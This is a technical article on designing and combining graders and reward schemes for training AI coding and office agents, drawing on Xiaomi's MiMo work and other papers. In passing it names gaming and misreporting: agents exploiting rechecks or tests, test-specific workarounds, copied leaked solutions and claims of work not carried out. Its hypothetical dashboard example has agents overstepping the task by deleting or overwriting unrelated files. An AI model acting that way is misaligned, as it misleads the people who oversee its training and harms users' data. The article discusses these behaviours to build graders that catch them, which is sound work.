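The rubrics did better than the tests, and combining the two worked better than either alone, but Claude wrote both in a limited number of turns. The result doesn't show that rubrics are better than the tests that come with a project, since the project's tests set the standard of correctness here.

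Grading 16 patches for one task cost $0.29 with a rubric and $0.52 with tests. Most of that was the cost of writing the rubric or the tests. Each additional patch cost about $0.003 to grade with a rubric and $0.001 with tests, so tests become cheaper overall after about 127 patches. A training run that samples 16 patches each time it visits a task would reach that point on the eighth visit.

A rubric can find faults that tests miss, but some of its objections are unhelpful. For patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 judged 54% of the rubric's objections useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were redundant, conflicted with the task or required a particular solution. People did not check these judgements. The original programmers' own patches scored only 0.82 on average, so a developer who required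 a near-perfect rubric score would reject many good patches.

Raghavendra and colleagues did not train a model on rubric scores, and a grader that picks good patches may still give poor rewards for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) showed this with two reward models that read a whole rollout and estimate the probability that it is correct. They were almost equally good at choosing among finished rollouts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when they were used as rewards, one supported steady learning and the other made training collapse.

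To choose among finished rollouts, a grader only has to rank a correct one first, but in training every rollout's score affects the update. Shum and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring AUC and calibration. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Calibration is good if, for example, about 90% of rollouts scored 0.9 are correct. The two reward models differed by 0.095 in AUC, and the better one was three times as well calibrated.

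They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with four kinds of reward. It reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified with tests alone and 54.8% with tests plus a good reward model. With the reward model alone, it improved faster at first but finished lower than with the combination. Combining the two had the same advantage on other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
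|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Reward model only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Combining tests with a reward model adds only 1.5 to 3 points over tests alone, but a bad reward model causes a large loss. The reward model was also trained on labels from test results, so it may have learned some of the tests' errors.

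### Comparing the four types

Each type of grader has a blind spot that another type can often cover.

| Grader | Evidence it inspects | Typical false pass | Typical false fail | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable test | The program's behaviour when run | A partial fix, because no test covers the remaining cases | A correct program that differs from the reference in an unstated detail | A container for every rollout, plus writing and checking the tests | Software with clearly defined behaviour |
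| Rule check | An answer, file, log or database | A harmful change in a place the rule doesn't examine | A correct answer in an unexpected form | Usually a fraction of a second per rollout, plus writing the rule | Exact values, required changes and forbidden changes |
| Visual grading | Images of the finished work | A button that looks right but does nothing | A good page with an unusual layout | Rendering, and often a vision model that reads several images | Layout, legibility and copying a design |
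| Rubric and judge model | Text, files and sometimes the record of the rollout | Partial work, or a claim that the agent didn't carry out | Good work that doesn't use the judge's expected wording | Model calls for every rollout, plus writing the criteria | Reports, advice and other open-ended work |

A developer can start by identifying the most serious mistake an agent could make on the task, then choose a grader that has access to evidence of it. For example, if the agent could delete customer records, the grader has to check the database, even if a judge can assess the final message well.

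### A weighted sum for a dashboard

Suppose an agent has to add a sales dashboard to a bicycle shop's internal website and write a short summary for the manager. Tests check the dashboard's totals and filters. A rule check gives 1 if the agent left all files outside the dashboard's folder unchanged and 0 otherwise. A vision model scores the page's appearance, and a judge scores the summary against a rubric.

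Three rollouts form a group. A works correctly but looks cramped. B looks excellent, but half its tests fail and it overwrote a file belonging to the shop's stock page. C works, looks good and has a clear summary, but it deleted an unrelated file of supplier contacts.

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum. The table uses a weight of 0.4 for the tests and 0.2 for each of the others. Its last two columns show what happens if a rollout must pass all the tests and the rule check to get any reward.

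| Rollout | Tests | Rules | Appearance | Rubric | Weighted sum | Advantage | Reward with required checks | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.82 | +0.10 | 0.82 | +0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0 | −0.27 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.76 | +0.04 | 0 | −0.27 |

Under the weighted sum, C scores above the group's mean of 0.72, so training reinforces it, including the step that deleted the supplier contacts. The rule check detected the deletion, but the other scores offset the failed check, as happened with the office documents that had one wrong number.

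Raising the weight of the rule check helps only in some groups. If the other weights keep their proportions, C falls below the mean in this group once the rule check's weight reaches about 0.29. But in a group of C and two rollouts like B, C has the highest score at any weight below 1, and training would reinforce the deletion. A required check prevents this because all three rollouts earn zero.

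The required checks take only a few lines of code:

```python
def reward(tests, rules, appearance, rubric):
    if tests < 1 or rules < 1:
        return 0
    return 0.6 + 0.2 * appearance + 0.2 * rubric
```

The 0.6 is the combined weight of the two required checks. It keeps a working dashboard well ahead of a broken one, even if the working one scores low on appearance and summary.

Shi and colleagues recommend this arrangement for office work, with strict checks for the central facts and detailed scores for everything else. *MiMo-V2.6* describes checks on its professional tasks for unwanted changes to unrelated files or databases, and C fails this kind of check. Code is better suited to these checks than a general judge. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether web agents had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, only about 7% of its warnings were correct.

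### What required checks cost

If a required check wrongly fails a piece of work, that work gets zero reward. Suppose a fourth dashboard, D, has the same scores as C but failed the rule check for a different reason. Its agent edited the website's menu so that the manager could find the new page. The menu file is outside the dashboard's folder, so the rule check gives D a score of 0 even though the edit was necessary. D is the best work in the group, but its reward is zero, so training would discourage it. The weighted sum would still have given it 0.76.

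The developer can fix this case by adding the menu file to the list of permitted changes. To find such cases, the developer has to read good rollouts that earned zero. The risk also grows with each new requirement, and WebGym's piano concert task, for example, has nine criteria.

The web results illustrate the wider trade-off. The next table is based on the earlier assumption that 30% of rollouts are correct, and on a further assumption that the rules and the GPT-4o judge make their errors independently.

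| A rollout passes if | False passes | False fails | *J* | Accepted rollouts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules accept it | 5% | 44% | 0.51 | 84% |
| The judge accepts it | 15% | 17% | 0.68 | 70% |
| Both accept it | 1% | 54% | 0.46 | 97% |
| Either accepts it | 19% | 7% | 0.73 | 67% |

Requiring both graders to pass a rollout nearly eliminates false passes but discards more than half of the correct work. Accepting a rollout if either grader passes it gives the highest *J*, but an agent then has two graders to try and needs to fool only one. Huang and colleagues rechecked rejected answers in this way, and one of their models learned to exploit the recheck. In practice the graders' errors probably overlap, because an attempt that looks convincing may deceive both. Requiring both would therefore remove fewer false passes than the table suggests.

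Required checks also reduce what the model can learn from failures. B and C have better-looking pages than A, but they get negative advantages, so training makes everything in those rollouts less likely, including the good design. If every rollout fails a required check, the model learns nothing from the group, even if some came much closer than others. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark task in which an agent has to find an approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. Its grader makes a single comparison at the end and returns 0 or 1, so an agent that gets most of the steps right scores the same as one that does nothing.

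Shum and colleagues combined test results with a reward model's score, *s*, which ranges from 0 to 1. A rollout receives 1 + *s* if it passes the tests, *s* if it finishes but fails them, and *s* − 0.5 if it doesn't finish. A rollout that passes therefore never scores below one that fails, but failing rollouts can still receive different scores.

This keeps the rollouts in order but doesn't guarantee that failures have negative advantages. Suppose one rollout passes with *s* = 0.1, and three fail with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The rewards are 1.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.55. The best failure gets an advantage of +0.35, so training reinforces it. That may help on a hard task if the rollout was close to correct, but it would be a bad result if the agent had deleted the supplier contacts. A developer could use a scale like this for incomplete work and reserve strict zeros for harmful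 actions and wrong central facts.

### Ranking only the rollouts that pass

A third way to combine graders is to compare only the rollouts that pass the required checks, as in the swimming pool booking page example. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaomi does this for coding tasks. The grader is a language model that can read files and run commands.

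The process has six steps.

1. The agent attempts a task 16 times and the tests mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. The training program keeps the group only if it contains both.
2. The grader receives all the attempts in one workspace, with the project, patches, test output and full records. It reads a summary of each attempt, then opens the parts that need a closer look and runs its own checks if necessary.
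3. If it confirms that an agent copied a leaked or published solution, that attempt's reward becomes zero.
4. It scores every remaining pass from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Their weights are 0.30 for the overall approach, 0.25 for precision, 0.20 for keeping changes small, 0.15 for avoiding side effects and 0.10 for following the project's conventions.
5. It sorts the passes into three tiers and ranks them within each tier, allowing ties. A top-tier patch needs at least 4 on every quality and no serious problem in how the agent worked. A patch goes to the bottom tier if, for example, it contains a workaround aimed at a particular test or an unrequested rewrite.
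6. Each pass gets a factor. The best patch in the top tier gets 1 and the others in that tier get 0.9. Middle-tier patches get between 0.85 and 0.4, and bottom-tier patches get 0.2.

The training program could simply multiply each passing rollout's advantage by its factor. But this shrinks the positive advantages and leaves the negative ones unchanged, so on balance the update pushes harder against failures than towards successes. Dong and colleagues correct this by multiplying all the positive advantages by one further number, which restores their original sum. If *A*ᵢ is the original advantage of rollout *i*, *f*ᵢ is its factor and *P* is the set of passing rollouts, the new advantage of a passing rollout is

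$$A_i^{\star} = \lambda f_i A_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_{j \in P} A_j}{\sum_{j \in P} f_j A_j}$$

and failed rollouts keep their original advantages. A patch gains credit if its factor is above the average of the passing patches and loses credit if it is below.

In the following example, four of eight rollouts pass, so each pass starts with +0.50 and each failure with −0.50. The passing patches have factors of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2, which makes λ about 1.36.

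| Rollout | Tests only | Advantages multiplied by factor | Rewards multiplied by factor | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pass (1) | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.63 | +0.68 |
| Second pass (0.9) | +0.50 | +0.45 | +0.53 | +0.61 |
| Middling pass (0.85) | +0.50 | +0.425 | +0.48 | +0.58 |
| Poor pass (0.2) | +0.50 | +0.10 | −0.17 | +0.14 |
| Each of four failures | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
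| Sum of all eight | 0 | −0.525 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column shows another method, multiplying the rewards by the factors before subtracting the group's mean. The advantages also add up to zero, but training then discourages the poor pass even though it solved the task. Redistribution still reinforces the poor pass, about one-fifth as strongly as the best one. With redistribution, the grader can therefore change how strongly a working patch counts, but its ranking alone can't turn the patch into a failure.

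Comparing patches within a group can hide that all the passing ones are bad. If all four passing patches had a factor of 0.2, an uncapped λ would be 5 and each pass would return to its original +0.50. Xiaomi caps λ at 1.5 and then subtracts the group's mean again. Each pass would then end up with about +0.33 and each failure with about −0.33, so the group would have less influence on training.

### What the comparison added in training

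Dong and colleagues tested the method by training MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the smaller of Xiaomi's two models, only on coding tasks. The table shows the model's results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, after 28 updates.

| Training method | Tasks solved | Average turns | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 50.2% | 132.3 | 191,900 |
| Advantages multiplied by factor | 56.2% | 143.5 | 236,000 |
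| Full redistribution | 62.2% | 111.6 | 172,900 |

The 12-point difference between the first and last rows exaggerates the benefit, because the tests-only run was getting worse. It had reached 58.5% at update 20, and the researchers stopped it at update 28. The run with redistribution continued and peaked at 63.4% at update 44, about 5 points above the tests-only run's 58.5%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the tests-only run levelled off at about 59%, while the full method reached 62.5% at update 52.

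The second row shows the results of training without restoring the positive advantages. Training rollouts grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens over 30 updates, compared with 46,500 to 69,900 when the advantages were restored. The model's choices also became much more random, and its DeepSWE score fell to 48.8% at update 20 before recovering. This fits the explanation that too much negative advantage destabilises training. As Dong and colleagues also argue, the result isn't evidence against multiplying the rewards instead, because that method keeps the advantages balanced.

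They did not compare groupwise grading with scoring each passing patch separately, so it is unclear how much the comparison itself contributed. They also didn't test whether a simple penalty for long rollouts would have stabilised the tests-only run. They report no error rates for the grader, so a developer who copies the method would have to measure how often the grader's rankings match those of experienced programmers.

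Claude Opus 5 judged patches from both runs on 30 DeepSWE tasks without being told which run had produced them. Patches from the full method averaged 4.03 out of 5, and the others averaged 3.70. Claude judged the same five qualities as the grader in training, so the higher average shows that the model learned what that grader rewarded. Finding out whether project maintainers would prefer those patches would require human reviewers.

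The comparison also took about 2,000 seconds per group with Claude Opus 5 as the grader. Xiaomi replaced it with a version of its own larger model, which took about 600 seconds, and had it grade finished groups while agents worked on other tasks. If the grader returns an unusable ranking, the training program uses the test results instead.

Redistribution can't help when every rollout passes, because the training program discards such groups. For some tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi therefore multiplies the test result by separate scores for the solution and the agent's behaviour. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, an agent writes the rubrics for these scores before training by comparing several attempts at the task. Two passing rollouts might earn 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the model can still learn from the difference. The weaker pass may get a negative advantage, as with any method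 that multiplies rewards, but this is easier to justify on a task the model already solves most of the time.

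## Training one model on tasks with different graders

The four graders of the bicycle shop's dashboard all scored the same rollouts, so a developer could change the graders' weights and see which rollout scored highest. An agent may also train on software, websites, memos and puzzles in one run, and each task may have its own grader. A passed test is never compared directly with a memo's rubric score, because advantages are calculated only among rollouts of the same task. But both tasks change the same parameters, and the one with the larger advantages changes them more.

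### Putting the graders on one scale

Suppose a batch contains one coding task and two memo tasks, with four rollouts each. For the first memo task, all four memos are equally good, so the judge's scores differ only because of noise. For the second, some memos are better than others.

| Group | Rewards | Minus the group's mean | Then divided by the group's standard deviation | Or divided by the domain's standard deviation |
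|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Memos, judge noise | 0.74, 0.76, 0.75, 0.75 | −0.01, +0.01, 0, 0 | −1.41, +1.41, 0, 0 | −0.09, +0.09, 0, 0 |
| Memos, real differences | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | +0.2, +0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | +1.79, +0.89, −0.89, −1.79 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the noisy difference between 0.74 and 0.76 more weight than the difference between a program that works and one that doesn't. Leaving out the division fixes this but creates a milder problem. The best memo in the last row then gets an advantage of +0.2, less than half that of a passing program, so the model learns more slowly from memos than from code, regardless of how much of the batch they make up. *MiMo-V2.6* leaves out the division in its formula for coding tasks.

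The last column divides the advantages of all the memo tasks in the batch by their common standard deviation. The noisy group's advantages stay small, while the memos as a whole count about as much as the code. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a similar method, called task advantage normalisation, in *AGENTRL*, a system for training one agent on several kinds of task. They pool the advantages of every token from one kind of task, so long rollouts count for more than in this table. They normalise because tasks differ in difficulty and length, and without a correction the agent may improve quickly on one task and hardly at all on another. They report that their design choices consistently helped.

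Pooling doesn't separate useful signal from noise. If every memo group in the batch contained only judge noise, dividing by the domain's standard deviation would raise that noise to the same level as the test results. A developer should therefore regrade some rollouts first, as with the bakery memos, and give the domain a lower weight if most of the variation comes from the judge. Doing this by hand takes longer with more graders, and NVIDIA used 21 verifiers and 37 datasets for its model Nemotron 3 Super.

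Two rubrics can also differ in scale. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes atomic rubrics, made of yes-or-no statements, from analytic ones, which score several qualities separately. Even two atomic rubrics may not be comparable, because meeting one more criterion raises the score by 0.2 if there are five equally weighted criteria but by only 0.01 if there are a hundred. Unless the scores are rescaled, each criterion in the shorter rubric would have 20 times as much influence.

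Rollout length can affect how much each task counts in training too. Across the 25 data sources Xiaomi measured, the average number of tokens in a rollout varied by a factor of 90. If the training program averaged its update over all the tokens in a batch, a task from the longest source could count 90 times as much as one from the shortest. Xiaomi's program averages within each task first, so every task counts equally. Xiaomi chose this method to stop responses from growing too quickly, but it also keeps domains with long rollouts from dominating.

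### Keeping the mix of tasks steady

When all 16 rollouts of a coding task pass, every advantage is zero, so Xiaomi's training program drops that group of rollouts and uses another. Rubric scores seldom tie across 16 rollouts, so the program usually keeps rubric groups. The following table shows what happens to a run that starts with equal numbers of coding and rubric groups, if every coding task has the same pass rate and no rubric group ever ties.

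| Pass rate on coding tasks | Coding groups in which all 16 pass | Coding share of the remaining groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 49% |
| 90% | 19% | 45% |
| 95% | 44% | 36% |
| 98% | 72% | 22% |

Real coding tasks vary in difficulty, so the program would drop even more of them at the same average pass rate. As the model gets better at coding, the run ends up, without anyone intending it, mostly training the model to satisfy a judge.

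Some of this drift is reasonable, since the model has little left to learn from a task it always solves. But a rubric group can stay in the batch just because the judge gave equally good memos slightly different scores. A developer could apply the same standard to both kinds of task by also dropping rubric groups whose scores vary no more than the judge's scores do when it grades a single memo repeatedly.

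Xiaomi instead sets a quota for each data source, which a scheduler called the Sample Mixer fills. If the batch needs *B* usable groups from a source and the program keeps a fraction *r* of that source's groups, the agents must attempt *B*/*r* groups. Xiaomi's batch has 1,568 tasks, of which 68%, or about 1,066, are coding tasks. If the program kept 56% of coding groups, as in the 95% row, the agents would have to attempt about 1,904 groups and discard 838, wasting about 13,400 rollouts per update. Quotas keep the mix steady, but they can waste many rollouts once a domain is nearly solved.

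To decide which source should supply the next rollout, the Sample Mixer gives each source *i* a weight

$$w_i = \alpha\,\frac{B_i}{r_i} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\max(B_i - A_i,\,0)}{r_i}$$

where *A*ᵢ is the number of usable groups the source has already supplied to the current batch. The first term reflects the source's normal demand and the second reflects what is still missing. Suppose coding has supplied 900 of its 1,066 groups, and web design, which never loses a group, has supplied 20 of 204. With normal demand alone (α = 1), design would get 10% of new rollouts. With the shortfall alone (α = 0), it would get 38%. Xiaomi sets α to 0.5, which gives design 15%.

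In a simulation with six sources, this compromise filled the quotas more evenly than using normal demand alone. The mix of sources occupying the machines also swung less than when the weights followed only the shortfall. The simulation didn't train a model, so it doesn't show whether steadier batches lead to better agents.

### Slow rollouts and slow graders

Rollout time varied by a factor of 66 across Xiaomi's sources. A slower source needs more rollouts in progress to supply the same number of finished ones. In the example above, if a coding rollout took 20 minutes and a design rollout took 60, design would make up 10% of the rollouts started but 24% of those running at any moment.

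If a program trains on rollouts in the order they finish, its early batches will fill with short, easy tasks and the hard ones will come later. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese developer MiniMax, this makes updates swing back and forth and destabilizes training. Training on rollouts in the order they started would preserve the mix of tasks, but one slow rollout could hold up thousands of others.

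MiniMax's training program can use finished rollouts in any order, but only within a window covering about the first 30% of the queue. With 1,000 rollouts in the queue, it can train on any of the first 300 as soon as that rollout finishes, but rollout 301 has to wait even if it is ready. The window moves forward only when the program has used the rollouts at its front. A wider window wastes less computing time but lets the batches drift further from the intended mix of tasks.

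Quotas alone don't solve this problem, because the short rollouts within a domain still finish first. Xiaomi found that at startup its slow sources supplied mainly their shorter rollouts, even when each source met its quota. The first batch also took about 1.8 times as long to collect as later ones. Xiaomi therefore fills some of the gaps in the first batch with stored rollouts from the slow sources.

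Slow rollouts also become outdated. Xiaomi interrupts unfinished rollouts when a batch is full and resumes them after the update, so the beginning and end of a rollout may come from different versions of the model. For each token, the training program computes the ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under the version that generated it. The program ignores the token if this ratio falls outside a set range, initially 0.2 to 5. A domain with slow rollouts may therefore lose more of its training signal than a domain with fast ones.

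A slow grader adds to the delay unless it runs alongside the agents, as Xiaomi's groupwise grader does. An unreliable grader can add errors. Suppose a judge times out on three of 16 memos and the program scores each of them zero, while the other 13 score 0.75. The three memos each get an advantage of −0.61, which would outweigh any ordinary difference in quality between the memos. Xiaomi's software can exclude rollouts that fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

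### The MiMo-V2.6 run

Xiaomi trained each of its two models on all the following domains in a single run.

| Domain | Share of tasks | Tasks per update | Main graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 68% | 1,066 | Tests, with a model that grades quality |
| Aesthetic design | 13% | 204 | Rubrics, similarity measures and comparison of rendered pages |
| General tool use | 12% | 188 | Rule checks and a judge model |
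| Cybersecurity | 4% | 63 | Rule check on the crash report |
| Context following | 3% | 47 | Not specified |

Grading took 12.7% of the compute used to train the larger model, compared with 43.8% for running the agents and 43.5% for updating the model. A more careful grader would therefore add a modest amount of compute at this scale, since doubling the compute for grading would raise the total by about an eighth.

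During the run, the larger model's score on the long software tasks of DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. Both models also improved overall on AutomationBench, which tests work across several business applications, and on Xiaomi's visual coding benchmark, though their scores fluctuated between checkpoints. One model can improve at coding, office work and web design in the same run, even with very different graders. But Xiaomi did not train a separate large model on each domain, so the run doesn't show whether training on one domain helped or hurt performance on the others.

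*MiMo-V2.6* also lists the technical problems that interrupted the first 30 updates. The larger model's run had to restart after update 14 because it lost its network connection to the grader. A fault in the machines that ran the cybersecurity tasks stopped the smaller model's run between updates 15 and 16, although those tasks made up only 4% of the batch. Machines also ran out of memory after startup, because the short rollouts that finished first led the scheduler to underestimate the length of the rest. In a mixed run, a failure in one domain's environment or grader can stop training on every domain, so a developer may do better to leave a domain out until both are reliable.

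The run doesn't show which graders mattered. Xiaomi compared coding runs with and without groupwise grading. It also compared two runs of the larger model that differed only in whether training could change the router, which sends each token to different groups of parameters. Neither experiment changed the mix of domains or replaced one type of grader with another on the same tasks. The gain on DeepSWE could have come from the tests, the groupwise grader, the other domains, the number of rollouts or a combination of them.

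### Four training sets, each with its own grader

Xiaomi has released four smaller training sets, one for each type of grader, and a 9-billion-parameter model to train on them. The model is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to imitate rollouts from MiMo in all four domains. Xiaomi then ran reinforcement learning on each domain separately, starting from this model each time. The last two columns give scores on Xiaomi's own benchmarks, whose tasks resemble those in the training sets.

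| Domain | Tasks | Grader | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3,000 | Executable tests | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| Reproducing security flaws | 1,000 | Rule checks | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| Knowledge work | 1,000 | Rubric judging | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| Web development | 2,000 | Visual grading | 64.0 | 72.4 |

Each type of grader was good enough for the model to improve on its own kind of task. These figures can't be used to rank the graders, because the tasks, starting scores and numbers of examples all differ. The largest gain came with rule checks, but they graded the cybersecurity tasks, where the model had the most room to improve.

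Results on public benchmarks were more mixed. The software model rose from 61.1 to 66.2 on SWE-bench Verified and from 44.6 to 47.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. The knowledge-work model gained 6.9 points on JobBench, a set of workplace tasks, and 5.3 on OfficeQA Pro, which tests question answering over business documents. It gained only 2.8 points each on AutomationBench and Toolathlon. The gains on Xiaomi's own benchmarks may therefore overstate how much the models would improve on unfamiliar work.

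Imitation contributed more than reinforcement learning. Over the 11 benchmarks that Xiaomi reports, learning from MiMo's rollouts raised the average score by about 16 points, and reinforcement learning added another 7.5. The imitation stage used all four domains together without having to reconcile graders' different scoring scales, because the model was learning to predict text and its updates used no grader scores. A developer with a strong model to copy could use imitation to cover many domains, then do the harder work of building graders only for the few that matter most.

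### Training specialists and distilling them

A developer can also avoid mixing graders by training a separate specialist for each domain and then combining them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi did this for an earlier model. Coding specialists learned from tests, while a judge with detailed rubrics scored qualities such as helpfulness and safety. A vision model scored web pages from recordings. Xiaomi then combined the specialists through distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the behaviour of others (its teachers).

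The student attempts a task itself, and the specialist for that domain reads the attempt. For each token *y*ₜ that the student wrote, the training program calculates the advantage

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

where each π is the probability that the model gave to that token at that point. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher would have given it 60%, the advantage is +1.10 and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the teacher would have given it only 5%, the advantage is −1.39.

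This puts all the domains on the same scale. A coding teacher may have learned from pass/fail tests and a writing teacher from fractional rubric scores, but both provide probabilities. The student gets a separate signal for every token instead of one score for a whole rollout. By default, however, Xiaomi adds a weighted advantage from the original type of grader, which brings back some of the mismatch in scale. The method can't correct for a bad grader, because a teacher that learned to exploit its tests will give high probability to the same exploit in the student's output.

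The table compares the student with the best teacher for each benchmark. For creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
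| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

On 10 of the 12 benchmarks that Xiaomi reports, the student scored above its best teacher or less than a point below it. The other two results contradict Xiaomi's claim that distillation preserves the best teacher's performance in every domain. On BrowseComp, the student closed only about a third of the gap to its teacher. In creative writing it got worse, even though its teacher was its own earlier version, so learning from the other teachers may have interfered. Xiaomi's figures compare the student only with its teachers, so they don't show how it would have done if it had been trained on all the domains together.

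For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi used both approaches. It ran the joint training first, then used distillation to add skills that it considered hard to grade, such as developing long games and doing scientific research. The teachers for these skills learned by imitating high-quality examples, so they needed no reward. Between the end of joint training and the end of distillation, the larger model's DeepSWE score went from 72.6 to 71.9 and the smaller one's went from 65.7 to 67.9. Adding the skills doesn't appear to have reduced either model's coding ability much.

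Training separate specialists lets one group replace a faulty grader and retrain one teacher without disturbing the rest, but it requires several training runs and a distillation stage. A joint run avoids the distillation stage, but a change to any grader changes the updates for the whole model.

### Other joint runs

MiniMax trains on reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general questions together. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* argues that training only on agent tasks risks making the model forget its general knowledge, and that training on the domains one after another makes the model lose some of what it learned from the previous domain. The paper gives no measurements to support this, so it is better read as the developers' experience than as a tested result.

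MiniMax shifts the mix during the run from reasoning and general questions toward coding and agent tasks. It also raises the difficulty within each domain and the maximum rollout length. The model solves harder tasks less often, so false passes make up a larger share of the rewarded rollouts. A developer who makes tasks harder should therefore audit the graders again.

MiniMax also rewards speed, using a method that makes scores comparable across tasks. It divides a rollout's duration by a reference time and gives a higher reward for a lower ratio. An agent that finishes in half the reference time gets the same speed reward whether the task normally takes two minutes or two hours. A penalty for each minute would have reduced the reward far more on long tasks.

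AGENTRL compares one model trained on five kinds of task with five specialists, a comparison the larger runs lack. The tasks were household chores in a text game, databases, knowledge graphs, an operating system and online shopping. Zhang and colleagues report that the joint model matched the best specialist on each task. The joint model also improved on BFCL-v3, a test of tool calls that wasn't part of its training.

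This is good evidence that joint training doesn't have to reduce performance. But all five kinds of task have outcomes that a program can usually check, such as the answer to a database query or the product an agent bought. They don't show what happens when some rewards come from a judge whose scores are noisy, inflated or easy to influence.

### The same tasks with different graders

The clearest evidence on changing the graders while keeping the tasks the same comes from shorter text tasks. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on about 11,000 mathematics, programming, translation and conversation tasks. In some runs, one reward model or one judge scored everything. In another, people picked a suitable grader for each domain: exact answers for mathematics, tests for programs, a mixture of text overlap and a reward model for translation, and a different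 reward model for conversation.

RLAR, the paper's own method, uses an agent based on GPT-5 to pick the grader for each task. If its library has no suitable grader, the agent searches for a public reward model or writes a checking program, and checks the new grader before adding it to the library. The table gives the average over all benchmarks and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

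| Grader in training | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 60.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| One general reward model | 23.5 | 11.3 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 as judge for everything | 39.9 | 72.0 | 45.9 | 92.0 |
| Graders that people picked by domain | 33.6 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 95.3 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 73.6 | 47.2 | 93.7 |

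Both models did worst when trained with the general reward model. Qwen scored zero on GSM8K because it wrote its answers in the wrong format, so the score doesn't show that it forgot how to do arithmetic. GSM8K requires four hash signs before the answer, while another mathematics set in the same run requires a box around it. Qwen started to use the box for both, and one domain interfered with the other because the reward model didn't penalise the wrong format. This suggests that much of Qwen's gain on GSM8K under the better graders came from learning the right format.

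Choosing a suitable grader for each domain was not enough either. Hand-picked graders helped Qwen a great deal but left Llama worse than before training. Feng and colleagues suggest that RLAR did better because its graders checked more, such as extra test cases and the formatting of answers. Another possible reason is that the runs used the version of GRPO that divides by each group's standard deviation, so small differences between translations or conversations could count as much as the difference between right and wrong answers in mathematics. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

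Feng and colleagues report gains of 10.4% and 61.9% for RLAR, but these are increases in average score over the untrained models. RLAR leads the GPT-5 judge by only 1.8 points for Llama and 1.3 for Qwen. The GPT-5 judge may have had an advantage on the conversation and translation benchmarks, because GPT-5 graded part of them. RLAR's clearer practical benefit is that it uses fewer tokens and less GPU time. A run with the GPT-5 judge used about 120 million tokens from the paid service and 288 GPU hours, while RLAR used 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU hours.

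Training Llama with the single judge raised its GSM8K score by 11.5 points, but lowered its score by 6.6 points on a harder mathematics set and by 4.0 points on a programming test, or about nine of the test's 223 problems. RLAR raised all three scores, though the programming gain was only one problem.

When Feng and colleagues removed RLAR's answer-checking programs, the models got worse at mathematics and programming, and when they removed its reward models, the models got worse at conversation and translation. Performance fell on almost every benchmark when RLAR picked a grader at random from its library. These results support using different types of grader for different domains, at least for short answers that need no tools.

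A separate test used 400 examples, each with one good response and three worse ones. The GPT-5.1 version of RLAR's selector chose a reward model that preferred the good response in 90.4% of examples. The best single reward model preferred it in 87.2%, and averaging the scores of the 50 leading models favored it in only 51.5%. Adding more graders to a task can therefore be much worse than choosing one good one, because poor graders make the combined score less accurate.

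### Transfer between domains

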